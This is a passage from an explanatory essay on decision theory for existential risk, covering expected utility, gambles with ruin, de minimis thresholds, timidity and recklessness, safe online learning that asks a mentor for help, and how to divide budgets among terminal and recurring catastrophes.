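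But moving people between balls assumes that the value of saving one person does not depend on who else survives, and this assumption fails for extinction. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die gives each person the same risk as the certain death of 80 million people selected at random, but only the first could prevent all future generations from existing. Carlsmith's argument is a reason not to dismiss a loss merely because it is unlikely, but we still have to decide how bad extinction would be. He accepts that expected utility theory leaves such judgements to us.

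### Armstrong on extreme events

Stuart Armstrong's *In conclusion* (2009) recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions but not for some extreme ones. Armstrong gives two reasons for following it in ordinary life. People who violate it may fall victim to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave them poorer. Even people who care about the spread of possible results as well as their average should usually follow expected utility, because combining many decisions narrows the spread relative to the total.

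Neither reason applies to an extreme event that happens only once. Nobody can run a money pump on a choice that never recurs, and no later choices will average out its result. Armstrong concludes that expected utility is then "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity". He would penalise extremely large standard deviations, as long as they are rare, and return gradually to expected utility as extreme events become more common.

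A simple version of this penalty can favour extinction. Suppose survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, and an act offers a 1% chance of survival. Its expected value is 1 and its standard deviation is about 10. If the rule subtracts more than about a tenth of the standard deviation, the act scores below zero, while certain extinction has a standard deviation of zero and scores zero. Armstrong's rule would need a further condition to avoid this result.

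It is also hard to say which events are isolated. A nuclear crisis, an engineered virus and an untested technology might each arise only once. But if we exempt each one as a special case, we may never consider their combined effect.

A discussion below Armstrong's post shows how the shape of a utility function can settle such a choice. He estimated that a charity working on risks from AI would benefit more than proportionally from extra money, so maximising expected utility might mean spending its whole income on lottery tickets. One commenter replied that if the charity needs a certain sum to succeed and anything less is useless, it should choose the plan most likely to raise that sum. Lottery tickets rarely pay out, so some other plan is probably better. When only two outcomes matter, maximising expected utility again means maximising the probability of the good one.

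### The repeated doubling gamble

Suppose someone can repeatedly accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of ending the world. If the world is now worth 1, accepting the first gamble has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, slightly more than the 1 from refusing. Accepting also has the higher expected value in every later round.

| Rounds | Chance of survival | Value if the world survives | Expected value |
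|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, expected value has risen by about 22%, although extinction is almost certain. The increase comes entirely from a 1-in-840 chance of a world 1,024 times as valuable.

Even a large group of civilisations could not rely on the average. If 1,000 of them each played ten rounds independently, about 1.2 would survive on average, but there would be a 30% chance that none did.

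The gamble also has no best stopping point, because each extra round raises the expected value. But anyone who keeps playing for ever is certain to lose everything.

Real decisions can have a similar structure but much smaller risks. Suppose that once a century a country at war uses a weapon with a three-in-a-million chance of ending all life. Its leaders may consider this risk negligible compared with the danger of defeat. If every such decision goes the same way, life will last about 33 million years on average. If technology makes these decisions more frequent, that average will be shorter.

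The leaders might decide differently if they cared about later generations. If the future could otherwise last ten million centuries, a three-in-a-million risk of ending it means losing 30 centuries' worth of value in expectation, which is a lot to give up to win a war. But a large enough benefit would still justify the risk, and the doubling gamble offers such a benefit in every round.

### Accepting the gamble or limiting utility

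Someone who maximises expected value can accept the gamble. They can say that if the world would really be twice as good, our reluctance shows only that we find it hard to appreciate such a large gain. The objection is that this policy makes extinction almost certain for the sake of a future that will almost certainly never exist.

Expected utility theory does not require us to accept the gamble. If extinction has a utility of 0 and the present world a utility of 1, refusing is consistent with the theory as long as the doubled world has a utility below 1/0.51, or about 1.96. If utility has an upper limit, we will eventually refuse, because utility cannot keep doubling.

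A limit on utility prevents endless gambling, but it can still permit a very dangerous series of gambles. Suppose each extra unit of value closes half the remaining gap to the highest possible utility. A world with one unit has half the maximum, and doubling its value would raise this to three-quarters. The gamble is worth 0.51 × 75%, or about 38% of the maximum, which is less than the 50% the world already has, so we should refuse it. But a world with only 0.01 units is much further from the limit, so we should accept three rounds before stopping. The chance of surviving all three is about 13%.

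### Maximising growth or forbidding ruin

Another approach is the rule for repeated betting that John Kelly developed at Bell Labs in the 1950s. Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet should stake 2% of their wealth on each one. After 1,000 bets, a typical gambler following this rule is about 22% richer. They never stake everything when there is a chance of losing, because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

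If we replace wealth with the value of the world, Kelly's rule rules out the doubling gamble. But it gives an infinitely bad score to every act with any chance of reducing that value to zero. If every available act carries some risk of extinction, they all tie, as they do under maximin. The rule works best when we can risk a small part of what we have, but a risk of extinction usually puts everything at stake. The main justification for the rule is that it produces faster growth over an unlimited series of bets, which assumes that the series continues.

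Nassim Taleb and several co-authors proposed a stricter approach in 2014. They distinguish ordinary losses from ruin, from which there is no recovery. They argue that we should not weigh ruin against benefits in the usual way, because even small risks of ruin build up if we keep taking them. They reserve this precaution for harm that could be both global and irreversible.

This reasoning is weaker for a risk that we take only once, especially if taking it would prevent recurring risks. Suppose a new technology carries a single 0.1% risk of extinction but would remove a natural hazard of 0.1% a century for the next 100 centuries. Without the technology, the total risk is about 9.5%, so a ban on technologies that could cause ruin would make extinction about 95 times as likely. Taleb and his co-authors could reply that inaction also risks ruin here, but then we have to compare the probabilities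 of ruin instead of forbidding one option.

### Ignoring small probabilities

We could also ignore probabilities below some threshold. Philosophers call a risk small enough to ignore "de minimis". Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and a thousand independent acts each carry a 0.09% risk of extinction. We would ignore the risk from every act, yet the probability that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59%.

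A defender can apply the threshold to policies instead of single acts. The policy of allowing all thousand acts carries a 59% risk, far above the threshold. But which acts belong to the same policy is unclear. If a thousand companies each perform one act, every company can say that its policy is below the threshold. If we instead treat everything humanity will ever do as one policy, the total risk will probably exceed the threshold, so we could not use the rule to ignore any act's risk.

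How finely we describe outcomes causes a similar difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) point out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that we can divide almost any outcome into many slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold. For example, we can divide a 10% risk of extinction this century into about 5,200 weekly risks of roughly 0.002% each.

They suggest a better version, "tail discounting", which considers the total probability of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. It ignores the worst outcomes, or uses them just to break ties, only if that total is below the threshold. The dates of extinction then no longer matter, but the result changes abruptly at the threshold. Improving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than improving a single life with a probability just above it.

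### Smith's normic version

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* proposes ignoring abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones. A possibility is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation, given our evidence. On Smith's view, people may ignore sufficiently abnormal possibilities, but they may also consider every possibility and maximise ordinary expected utility.

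Smith's motivating example is a choice between two grocery shops. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so taking it slightly raises the chance of colliding with the car of an envoy whose negotiations would have prevented a nuclear war. If we include this possibility, it could outweigh differences in distance and price. Smith thinks we may reasonably leave it out.

Smith replies to three objections from Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson. They point out that the rule can permit an act that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose two acts have the same result in every state except one, in which the second causes extinction. If that state is abnormal enough, the rule treats the acts as equally good. Smith suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties, but this helps only when the tie is exact. If the safer act costs one dollar more, it looks worse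 when the abnormal state is ignored, and the rule permits the dangerous act.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the rule can ignore risks that are easy to reduce. Early Lyme disease, for instance, may have no symptoms but is treatable. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A tick bite or a rash would make the disease less abnormal, but someone with no symptoms and no known exposure can reasonably ignore it when booking a trip.

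Their remaining objection concerns severity. High levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are rare in building materials but dangerous to health. Smith replies that a high level would need special explanation if the materials had already passed a thorough test, but not if we knew only that the average was low. He accepts that his rule can ignore some extremely severe possibilities and thinks this is correct, as in the grocery example.

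Whether Smith's rule lets us ignore the risk from the thousand acts depends on how we know the risk. If the 0.09% comes only from statistics, an extinction would not need special explanation, so the rule requires us to consider it. If each act could cause extinction only through a failure that would need special explanation, we may ignore it. Considering the acts together does not change this, because under the axioms Smith uses, the possibility that at least one failure happens is as abnormal as the least abnormal failure. The rule would therefore let us ignore the combined risk, even at 59%.

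### Timidity and recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty also arises without thresholds. They imagine a person on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Every exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the chance of any extra life is less than 1 in 10^21.

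A theory is "reckless" if it implies that every such deal is worth taking. It then ranks a tiny chance of a sufficiently large gain above any certain gain. A theory is "timid" if it implies that, at some point, no increase in the gain makes up for a slightly lower probability of getting it. The only other possibility is to deny transitivity, so that each deal could be better than the one before even though the last was not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept this.

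Refusing the doubling gamble does not by itself make a theory timid, because someone could refuse it and still accept many of the devil's offers. The devil offers ten times as much for a 0.1% loss of probability, which is far better than twice as much for a 49% loss.

Expected value theory is reckless if the value of outcomes has no upper limit, and timid if it does. Risk-weighted expected utility does not avoid the problem. It may give a large gain a weight much smaller than its probability, but as long as that weight is positive and utility has no limit, a large enough gain compensates. Carlsmith also accepts that unlimited utility leads to this result and gives this as one reason for his interest in bounded utility.

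Timid theories also have strange consequences. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to the limit on utility, and they must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. Under a theory with such a limit, the first gamble is better, because avoiding the extra hour of misery matters more than gaining the additional happy years.

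Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument against timidity in which no step takes away a large benefit. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can modify it so that, if it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This seems clearly better. We can then multiply the larger number by ten and subtract one from the smaller, and repeat this until the smaller number reaches zero. The machine now has a 9.9% chance of saving an immense number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, a large enough gain can compensate for a small fall in probability, which a timid theory sometimes denies.

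Reckless theories have problems that are at least as serious. According to Beckstead and Thomas, they conflict with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and they rank any chance, however small, of an infinite gain above any certain finite gain.

The probability rule is extremely timid when applied to terminal catastrophe. It treats all surviving futures as equally good, so no improvement in those futures can compensate for even a tiny increase in extinction risk. Maximising the expected value of an unlimited future is reckless, since it can favour almost certain extinction in return for a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast civilisation. Any less extreme rule will still be either timid or reckless if it is transitive.

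### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Computer scientists face a practical version of the averaging problem when they design systems that learn by trial and error. In standard online learning, researchers design a program to make a series of choices that yield a large total payoff. They measure its "regret", the gap between its performance and that of a reference policy. They usually consider the program successful if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

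In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that this standard is unsafe when some mistakes are permanent. A robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The program tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The probability of surviving many centuries is a product of the same form.

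The change from a sum to a product requires a much stronger guarantee. Suppose a program runs for T rounds and its chance of catastrophe in each is 1/√T. Compared with a perfectly safe policy, its average regret approaches zero as T grows. But with 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2 in 10^44. For that chance to be about 99%, the risk would have to be one in a million per round. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero, not just the average.

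A program cannot meet this standard by trying unfamiliar actions, because any of them might be disastrous. The model instead lets it ask a mentor, such as a human driver, what to do, and assumes that an action which is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Even then, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case a program that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The program has to guess in too many situations that it knows nothing about.

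The result is better if the mentor follows a policy simple enough for a program to learn in the standard setting, where catastrophe is impossible. The program can then act on what it has learned when a situation is familiar and ask for help when it isn't. As the planned number of rounds grows, both its total regret and its rate of asking approach zero. The program achieves this by applying a stricter test of familiarity when the planned number of rounds is larger.

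In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general version of this result. They measure regret by the difference between the logarithms of the two products, which is the program's cumulative hazard minus the mentor's. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, and we leave out some factors that matter less as T grows, the bounds are:

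| | Total regret | Number of requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| 2025 paper | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The newer result allows fewer requests for help, but its bound on regret falls slightly more slowly. Both regret bounds can fall very slowly in complex situations. When n is 10, halving the newer one takes about four million times as many rounds.

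The 2025 paper also bounds the sum of the payoffs and interprets this bound as a limit on total irreversible damage. The total regret approaches zero for the sum as well as for the product. Both objectives are easy to satisfy together here because the program's additional risk becomes so small that the two objectives nearly coincide.

The program also has to do useful work, since it could otherwise stay safe by doing nothing. Some earlier research measured regret only from the program's current position, so a program that had already caused a permanent disaster could still get a perfect score by acting as well as possible afterwards. Plaut and colleagues compare the program with a mentor who started where it did and may have avoided the disaster. They prove that a program can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent.

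These guarantees depend on the mentor's own safety. If the mentor's policy carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a program that matches it carries about the same risk. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines the case where a program has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Its algorithm explores only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. If every situation is very different from all earlier ones, the program cannot explore safely, and no algorithm can achieve even the weaker standard of an average regret that approaches zero.

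## Choosing which existential risks to reduce

The same money might reduce either of two risks by ten percentage points. These reductions are worth the same if the catastrophes are non-terminal and equally bad, but one can be worth many times as much as the other if the catastrophes are terminal.

### Why terminal risks multiply

Suppose two independent dangers have probabilities of 90% and 10%. If both are non-terminal, the expected number of catastrophes is 1, and reducing either probability by ten percentage points lowers the expected number to 0.9. The count rule therefore ranks the two reductions equally.

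If both dangers are terminal, humanity has to survive both, so we multiply the two chances of survival.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk | Summed risk | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 9% |
| Ten points off the larger risk | 80% | 10% | 0.9 | 18% |
| Ten points off the smaller risk | 90% | 0% | 0.9 | 10% |

The sum of the risks falls by the same amount in both cases, but reducing the larger risk raises the probability of survival by nine percentage points, while removing the smaller one raises it by only one.

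We can turn this into a general ranking. Let S be the survival probability, which is the product of (1 − p) over all the dangers. Lowering one danger's probability from p to p − Δp replaces the factor 1 − p with 1 − p + Δp, so the gain in survival probability is

S × Δp/(1 − p)

Since S is initially the same for every act, the best act has the highest Δp/(1 − p). In the example, this ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the larger risk and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the smaller one. The ranking also works for dangers that affect each other, as long as p is the probability that a danger causes extinction if nothing else does, and the act leaves the other dangers unchanged.

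When all the risks are small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the correction hardly matters. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 10% from artificial general intelligence and 0.1% from nuclear war. On these figures, reducing the AI risk is worth only about 11% more than reducing the nuclear risk by the same absolute amount. A difference in cost could easily outweigh that advantage.

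The gain from reducing a terminal risk also depends on background risk, which is the terminal risk from all other sources. In the example, removing the 10% danger achieves little because the 90% danger would probably cause extinction anyway.

This dependence can produce increasing returns. If two independent terminal dangers each have a probability of 90%, the survival probability is 1%. Removing one raises it to 10%, and removing both raises it to 100%. Suppose each removal costs as much as a 20-point rise in survival probability is worth. A funder who judged the two projects separately would reject both, since each alone would gain only nine points, but together they would gain 99 points for a cost equivalent to 40.

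### How people divide a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people allow for this multiplication. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided $100 million among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. The aim was to minimise the probability that any of them happened.

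Elga and colleagues describe each disaster by s, the probability of avoiding it without any spending, and a, the increase in that probability if the whole budget goes to it. They assume that smaller amounts have a proportionate effect. The best allocation then depends only on the ratio s/a, which they call "complacency", and money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. This is the same ranking as before, because s is 1 − p and a is the possible reduction in p.

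Spending a given fraction of the budget on a disaster adds that fraction to its ratio s/a. Suppose disaster A has s = 10% and a = 20 percentage points, B has 40% and 40 points, and C has 60% and 30 points. Their ratios are 0.5, 1 and 2. The first half of the budget should go to A, which brings its ratio up to B's. The rest should go equally to A and B, and C should receive nothing.

| Allocation | Avoid A | Avoid B | Avoid C | Avoid all three |
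|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 10% | 40% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Everything on B | 10% | 80% | 60% | 4.8% |
| One third each | 16.7% | 53.3% | 70% | 6.2% |
| Three quarters on A, one quarter on B | 25% | 50% | 60% | 7.5% |

Someone who added the three probabilities instead of multiplying them would spend everything on B, where money has the largest effect. Elga and colleagues checked whether participants were solving this additive problem by mistake, and the answers did not fit that explanation. However, they did not give people a separate additive task.

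The analysis covered 2,072 people in the United States, each of whom solved six of 120 problems. In the first experiment, 783 people read how much spending would reduce the probability of each disaster. They divided the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one disaster receives all the money and about 1.10 if all three receive equal shares. The average was 1.03 for the participants and 0.83 for the best allocations. Averaging across people may explain part of the gap, because the average of two people's allocations can look even when each person favours a different disaster.

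Participants also paid too little attention to the existing chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people consider the existing chance of survival (s) and the effect of spending (a) separately, without calculating the ratio. The best allocations corresponded to weights of 3.63 on s and 2.98 on a, while participants' choices corresponded to weights of 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore gave the effect of spending about four-fifths of the weight it should have had, and the existing chance of survival only about a quarter.

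The second experiment presented the same problems in two other ways. One group of 797 people read about the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which makes the best use of the money easier to identify. Neither presentation helped, as the correlation between people's allocations and the best ones was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

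Elga and colleagues report no significant difference between the average allocations in the three versions, but this comparison could not have shown one, because the three shares in every problem add up to 100% and their average is always a third. A further analysis that allowed for this constraint also found no significant effect. Given the lower correlations, the new wording may still have made people's choices worse.

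Elga and colleagues conclude that people rely on rules of thumb better suited to problems where benefits add up. They compare spreading a budget evenly to the way some people divide retirement savings among whatever funds are on offer. They do not know why people use these rules. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total existential risk, so that nobody has to compare separate projects.

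The experiment probably exaggerates how much these errors matter in practice. The existing chances of survival ranged from 1% to 99%, so many of the disasters were far more likely than real ones are usually estimated to be. When every risk is small, ignoring the existing chance of survival does little harm. Spreading money also makes more sense if the first million dollars achieves more than the tenth, but in the experiment every dollar spent on a given disaster had the same effect. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant returns is unrealistic, and that policymakers might choose differently from the general public.

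### Uncertain background risk

Ranking by Δp/(1 − p) favours work on large risks when humanity has to survive all the dangers in the same future. If we don't know how dangerous the world is, we may instead have to choose between acts that help in different possible worlds.

Suppose a dangerous world and a safer world are equally likely. The cumulative hazard, which is minus the logarithm of the survival probability, is 3 in the dangerous world and 0.1 in the safer one. One act would lower the hazard by 0.5 in the dangerous world only, and another would lower it by 0.1 in the safer world only.

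| | Survival in the dangerous world | Survival in the safer world | Expected cumulative hazard | Overall survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 5.0% | 90.5% | 1.55 | 47.7% |
| Cut of 0.5 in the dangerous world | 8.2% | 90.5% | 1.30 | 49.3% |
| Cut of 0.1 in the safer world | 5.0% | 100% | 1.50 | 52.5% |

Cutting the hazard in the dangerous world lowers the expected cumulative hazard by 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the other act. But it raises the survival probability by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the other act. Minimising the expected cumulative hazard would therefore select the wrong act.

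For small cuts, the gain in survival probability is roughly the sum, over all the possible worlds, of

probability of the world × survival probability in that world × cut in its cumulative hazard

An equal cut is worth about 18 times as much in the safer world, because humanity is 18 times as likely to survive there. For the same reason, reducing one century's risk is less valuable in Thorstad's model when later centuries are dangerous.

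Reducing risk in the dangerous world is still sometimes the better choice. Cutting its hazard by 2 would raise its survival probability from 5% to 37%, and the overall survival probability by about 16 percentage points. The dangerous world offers the larger gain whenever we can cut its hazard by more than about 1.07. Small improvements are best made where humanity would probably survive anyway, but an act that could remove most of the danger may be worth more where survival is unlikely.

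### Which world an act saves

Two acts that raise the probability of survival equally may still differ in the value of the futures they save. Trammell, in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that we should consider how good the future would be if our act were what prevented extinction.

In his example, people may become steadily more peaceful, or some level of anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep causing wars. Asteroids threaten both kinds of world equally, whereas nuclear war is more likely in a violent one. Preventing nuclear war therefore disproportionately saves violent worlds, whose long-term futures may be worse.

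Suppose the peaceful hypothesis has a 60% probability and implies a future worth 100, while the violent hypothesis has a 40% probability and implies a future worth 10. Asteroid defence would raise the survival probability by one percentage point under either hypothesis. A nuclear treaty would raise it by 0.2 points under the peaceful hypothesis and by 3 points under the violent one. Overall, the treaty raises the survival probability more, by 1.32 points compared with 1 for asteroid defence, but asteroid defence has the larger expected gain in value, at 0.64 compared with 0.24.

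The treaty could do harm if the violent future were worse than extinction. If that future had a value of −50 instead of 10, asteroid defence would gain 0.4 and the treaty would lose 0.48. Trammell compares nuclear war in this extreme case to a fuse that turns off the lights before the house burns down.

Maximising the survival probability is the same as maximising expected value only if survival is worth the same under every act. Trammell shows that this condition can fail even if no act changes what any surviving world is like, because acts can change which worlds survive.

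How much this matters depends on whether a near-catastrophe is evidence about the distant future. A commenter pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are not evidence that people are violent. Trammell agreed that work against nuclear war might then differ little from asteroid defence, although any part of it that prevents deliberate attacks would still favour violent worlds. Another commenter argued that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances and varies from person to person. A leader's decision to start a war would then be weak evidence of how people will behave in a million years.

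A third commenter expected the value of the future to depend mainly on broader considerations, such as the tendency of most agents to seek what makes them happy. Trammell accepted that a full analysis might still support simply minimising existential risk, but he thought we should do that analysis first, unless we are already very confident of the answer or disaster is close.

The argument can also favour some forms of prevention over others. If a defence against one type of engineered virus ever saved humanity, somebody must have been able and willing to release the virus. That person might also have tried other weapons, so a broader defence could be better. Trammell notes that encouraging people to care about more of their fellow beings would reduce the risk of war only if it made them more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones.

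### When averting every catastrophe is a mistake

Large projects to avert recurring, non-terminal catastrophes cannot always be judged separately. Their reductions in the expected number of catastrophes add up, but their costs can interact even when the dangers are independent. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society can be wrong to carry out a set of projects even if each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

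They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up to avert the catastrophe. The cost is the share it would actually have to give up. Their parameter η, like γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises.

In their simplest example, η is 2, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society averts them. Each would halve later consumption. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods, so it is −(1 + 4) = −5 if society averts neither and −(1 + 2) = −3 if it averts one at no cost. Giving up 40% of consumption in both periods to avert one would lower welfare from −3 to −3/0.6 = −5, the same as averting neither, so 40% is the most society would give up.

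Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the test on its own, because 35% is less than 40%. Averting one gives a welfare of −3/0.65 = −4.62. Averting both gives −2/0.65² = −4.73, which is better than doing nothing but worse than averting only one. After paying for the first project, society is poorer today and expects to be richer later, so the second project requires a more painful sacrifice for a smaller benefit.

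Their main model lets catastrophes of many kinds happen repeatedly at random, each permanently lowering consumption. In this model, "benefits add" but "costs multiply". If B is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the cost, both measured in terms of utility, the best set of projects is the one that maximises

(1 + sum of the benefits)/(product of (1 + K) for each project)

One of their examples has three catastrophes. Averting the first has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting either of the other two has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

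| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| First | 1.33 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

If society applies a cost-benefit test to each project separately, it approves all three, for a score of 1.37. If it chooses the best project first and then adds others while the score rises, it ends up with the first and second, for a score of 1.39. The best choice is the second and third, even though the first is the best single project. No shortcut works in general, so society may have to compare every possible combination.

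Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to seven real dangers: a severe epidemic, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them alone would pass a cost-benefit test. If η is 2, society should avert all but earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. If η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A higher η gives more weight to severe losses, and they assume the climate catastrophe is rare but very damaging. They stress that their inputs are rough, and some, such as those for nuclear terrorism, are subjective estimates.

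The model also covers projects that make a catastrophe less likely without eliminating the risk. Society would pay more than half as much to halve the likelihood of a catastrophe as to eliminate it. In related work, Martin and Pindyck studied catastrophes that kill people instead of making them poorer, and found that avoiding a given chance of death is worth at least as much as avoiding a drop in consumption five times as large.

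Two checks can reduce the number of combinations to compare. Averting a catastrophe is never worthwhile if it costs more than society would pay with all the other catastrophes still to come, and always worthwhile if it costs less than society would pay if that catastrophe were the only one. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 40% to avert one catastrophe if the other were still going to happen, and 33% if there were no other. It should therefore avert both if each costs 30% to avert. Only costs between 33% and 40% require comparing combinations.

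Ordinary cost-benefit tests work well if the projects are small in total compared with the economy, or if η is 1. Otherwise, averting one recurring catastrophe makes it less worthwhile to avert the next, while removing one terminal danger makes it more worthwhile to remove the next. Terminal dangers also make it less worthwhile to avert a later recurring catastrophe, since there may be nobody left to benefit.

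### Ord's portfolio rule

Ord offers a simpler guide to dividing resources among existential risks. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes his rule that the ideal global portfolio gives resources to each risk "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". The rule applies when the risks are equally easy to reduce, or when we have no idea which are easier.

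Whether the rule is right depends on what "equally tractable" means. Suppose one danger has a cumulative hazard of 0.1 and another has 0.01, and the world spends in proportion, with $100 million on the first and $10 million on the second. Another $1 million would raise spending on the larger danger by 1% or on the smaller one by 10%. If the same percentage rise in spending always removes the same fraction of a danger's original hazard, the extra million would remove ten times as large a fraction of the smaller hazard, which is one-tenth the size. It would therefore reduce the total hazard by the same amount whichever danger it was spent on, so the proportional split is best.

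Other assumptions about returns lead to different splits. Suppose every $1 million spent on a danger halves what remains of it, and the world has $10 million to spend. The proportional rule gives about $9.1 million to the larger danger and $0.9 million to the smaller one, which leaves a total hazard of 0.0055. A split of $6.7 million and $3.3 million would leave 0.0020. Elga and colleagues studied a version of the problem in which a dollar removes the same number of percentage points from either danger. In that case, all the money should go to the larger danger until the two are equal.

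Cumulative hazard is a better measure of a terminal danger's contribution to total risk than probability, because the hazards add up to the total. If two dangers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, their cumulative hazards are 2.30 and 0.105, so their contributions are split 22 to one rather than nine to one. For risks of 10% or less, the two measures give almost the same shares.

The contributions of different risks can also overlap. Ord estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if we knew there would be no war between the great powers. He puts the total risk at one in six, so by his estimates such a war contributes more than a percentage point, which is more than most of the specific dangers he examines. But much of that contribution would come through other dangers, such as nuclear weapons. If we give war a share of the budget and also give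 nuclear weapons their full share, we count some of the risk twice.

Connections between dangers can greatly change the value of a project. Ord recommends comparing the results when dangers are independent, always occur together, or never occur together. Suppose two terminal dangers each have a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the total risk is 19%, and removing one danger lowers it by nine percentage points. If they never occur together, the total is 20%, and removing one lowers it by ten points. If they always occur together, the total is 10%, and removing only one doesn't lower it.

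Ignorance about tractability is a weaker basis for the rule than evidence that the dangers are equally tractable, because we may be able to learn more. One proposal in the notes is to spend part of the budget on finding out what works. Suppose two dangers are equally large, and $100 million would reduce one by one percentage point but have no effect on the other. If we don't know which is which, splitting the money equally reduces the risk by 0.5 points. Spending $10 million to find out, and the remaining $90 million on the right danger, reduces it by 0.9 points.

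The rule describes how the whole world should divide its resources, so a single donor should not copy it. If the world already spends too much on one danger, a donor should give only to the others until the balance improves. Ord recommends that individuals and small groups usually concentrate on one risk.

### Catastrophes that harm people alive today

These ways of ranking terminal risks give no weight to a catastrophe that leaves humanity's long-term prospects intact. Such a catastrophe would still be terrible for the people it killed. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this harm alone justifies far more prevention, even if future generations do not matter.

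They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Based on Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

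Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the U.S. Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

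The package therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the lives that extinction would prevent are given no value. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley calculate benefits of more than 20 times the cost. The package would cost about $120 a year per American, which is small enough that Martin and Pindyck's warning about large projects hardly applies. The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a judgement. With Shulman and Thornley's other cautious assumptions, the package would need to reduce the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points to be worth $400 billion.

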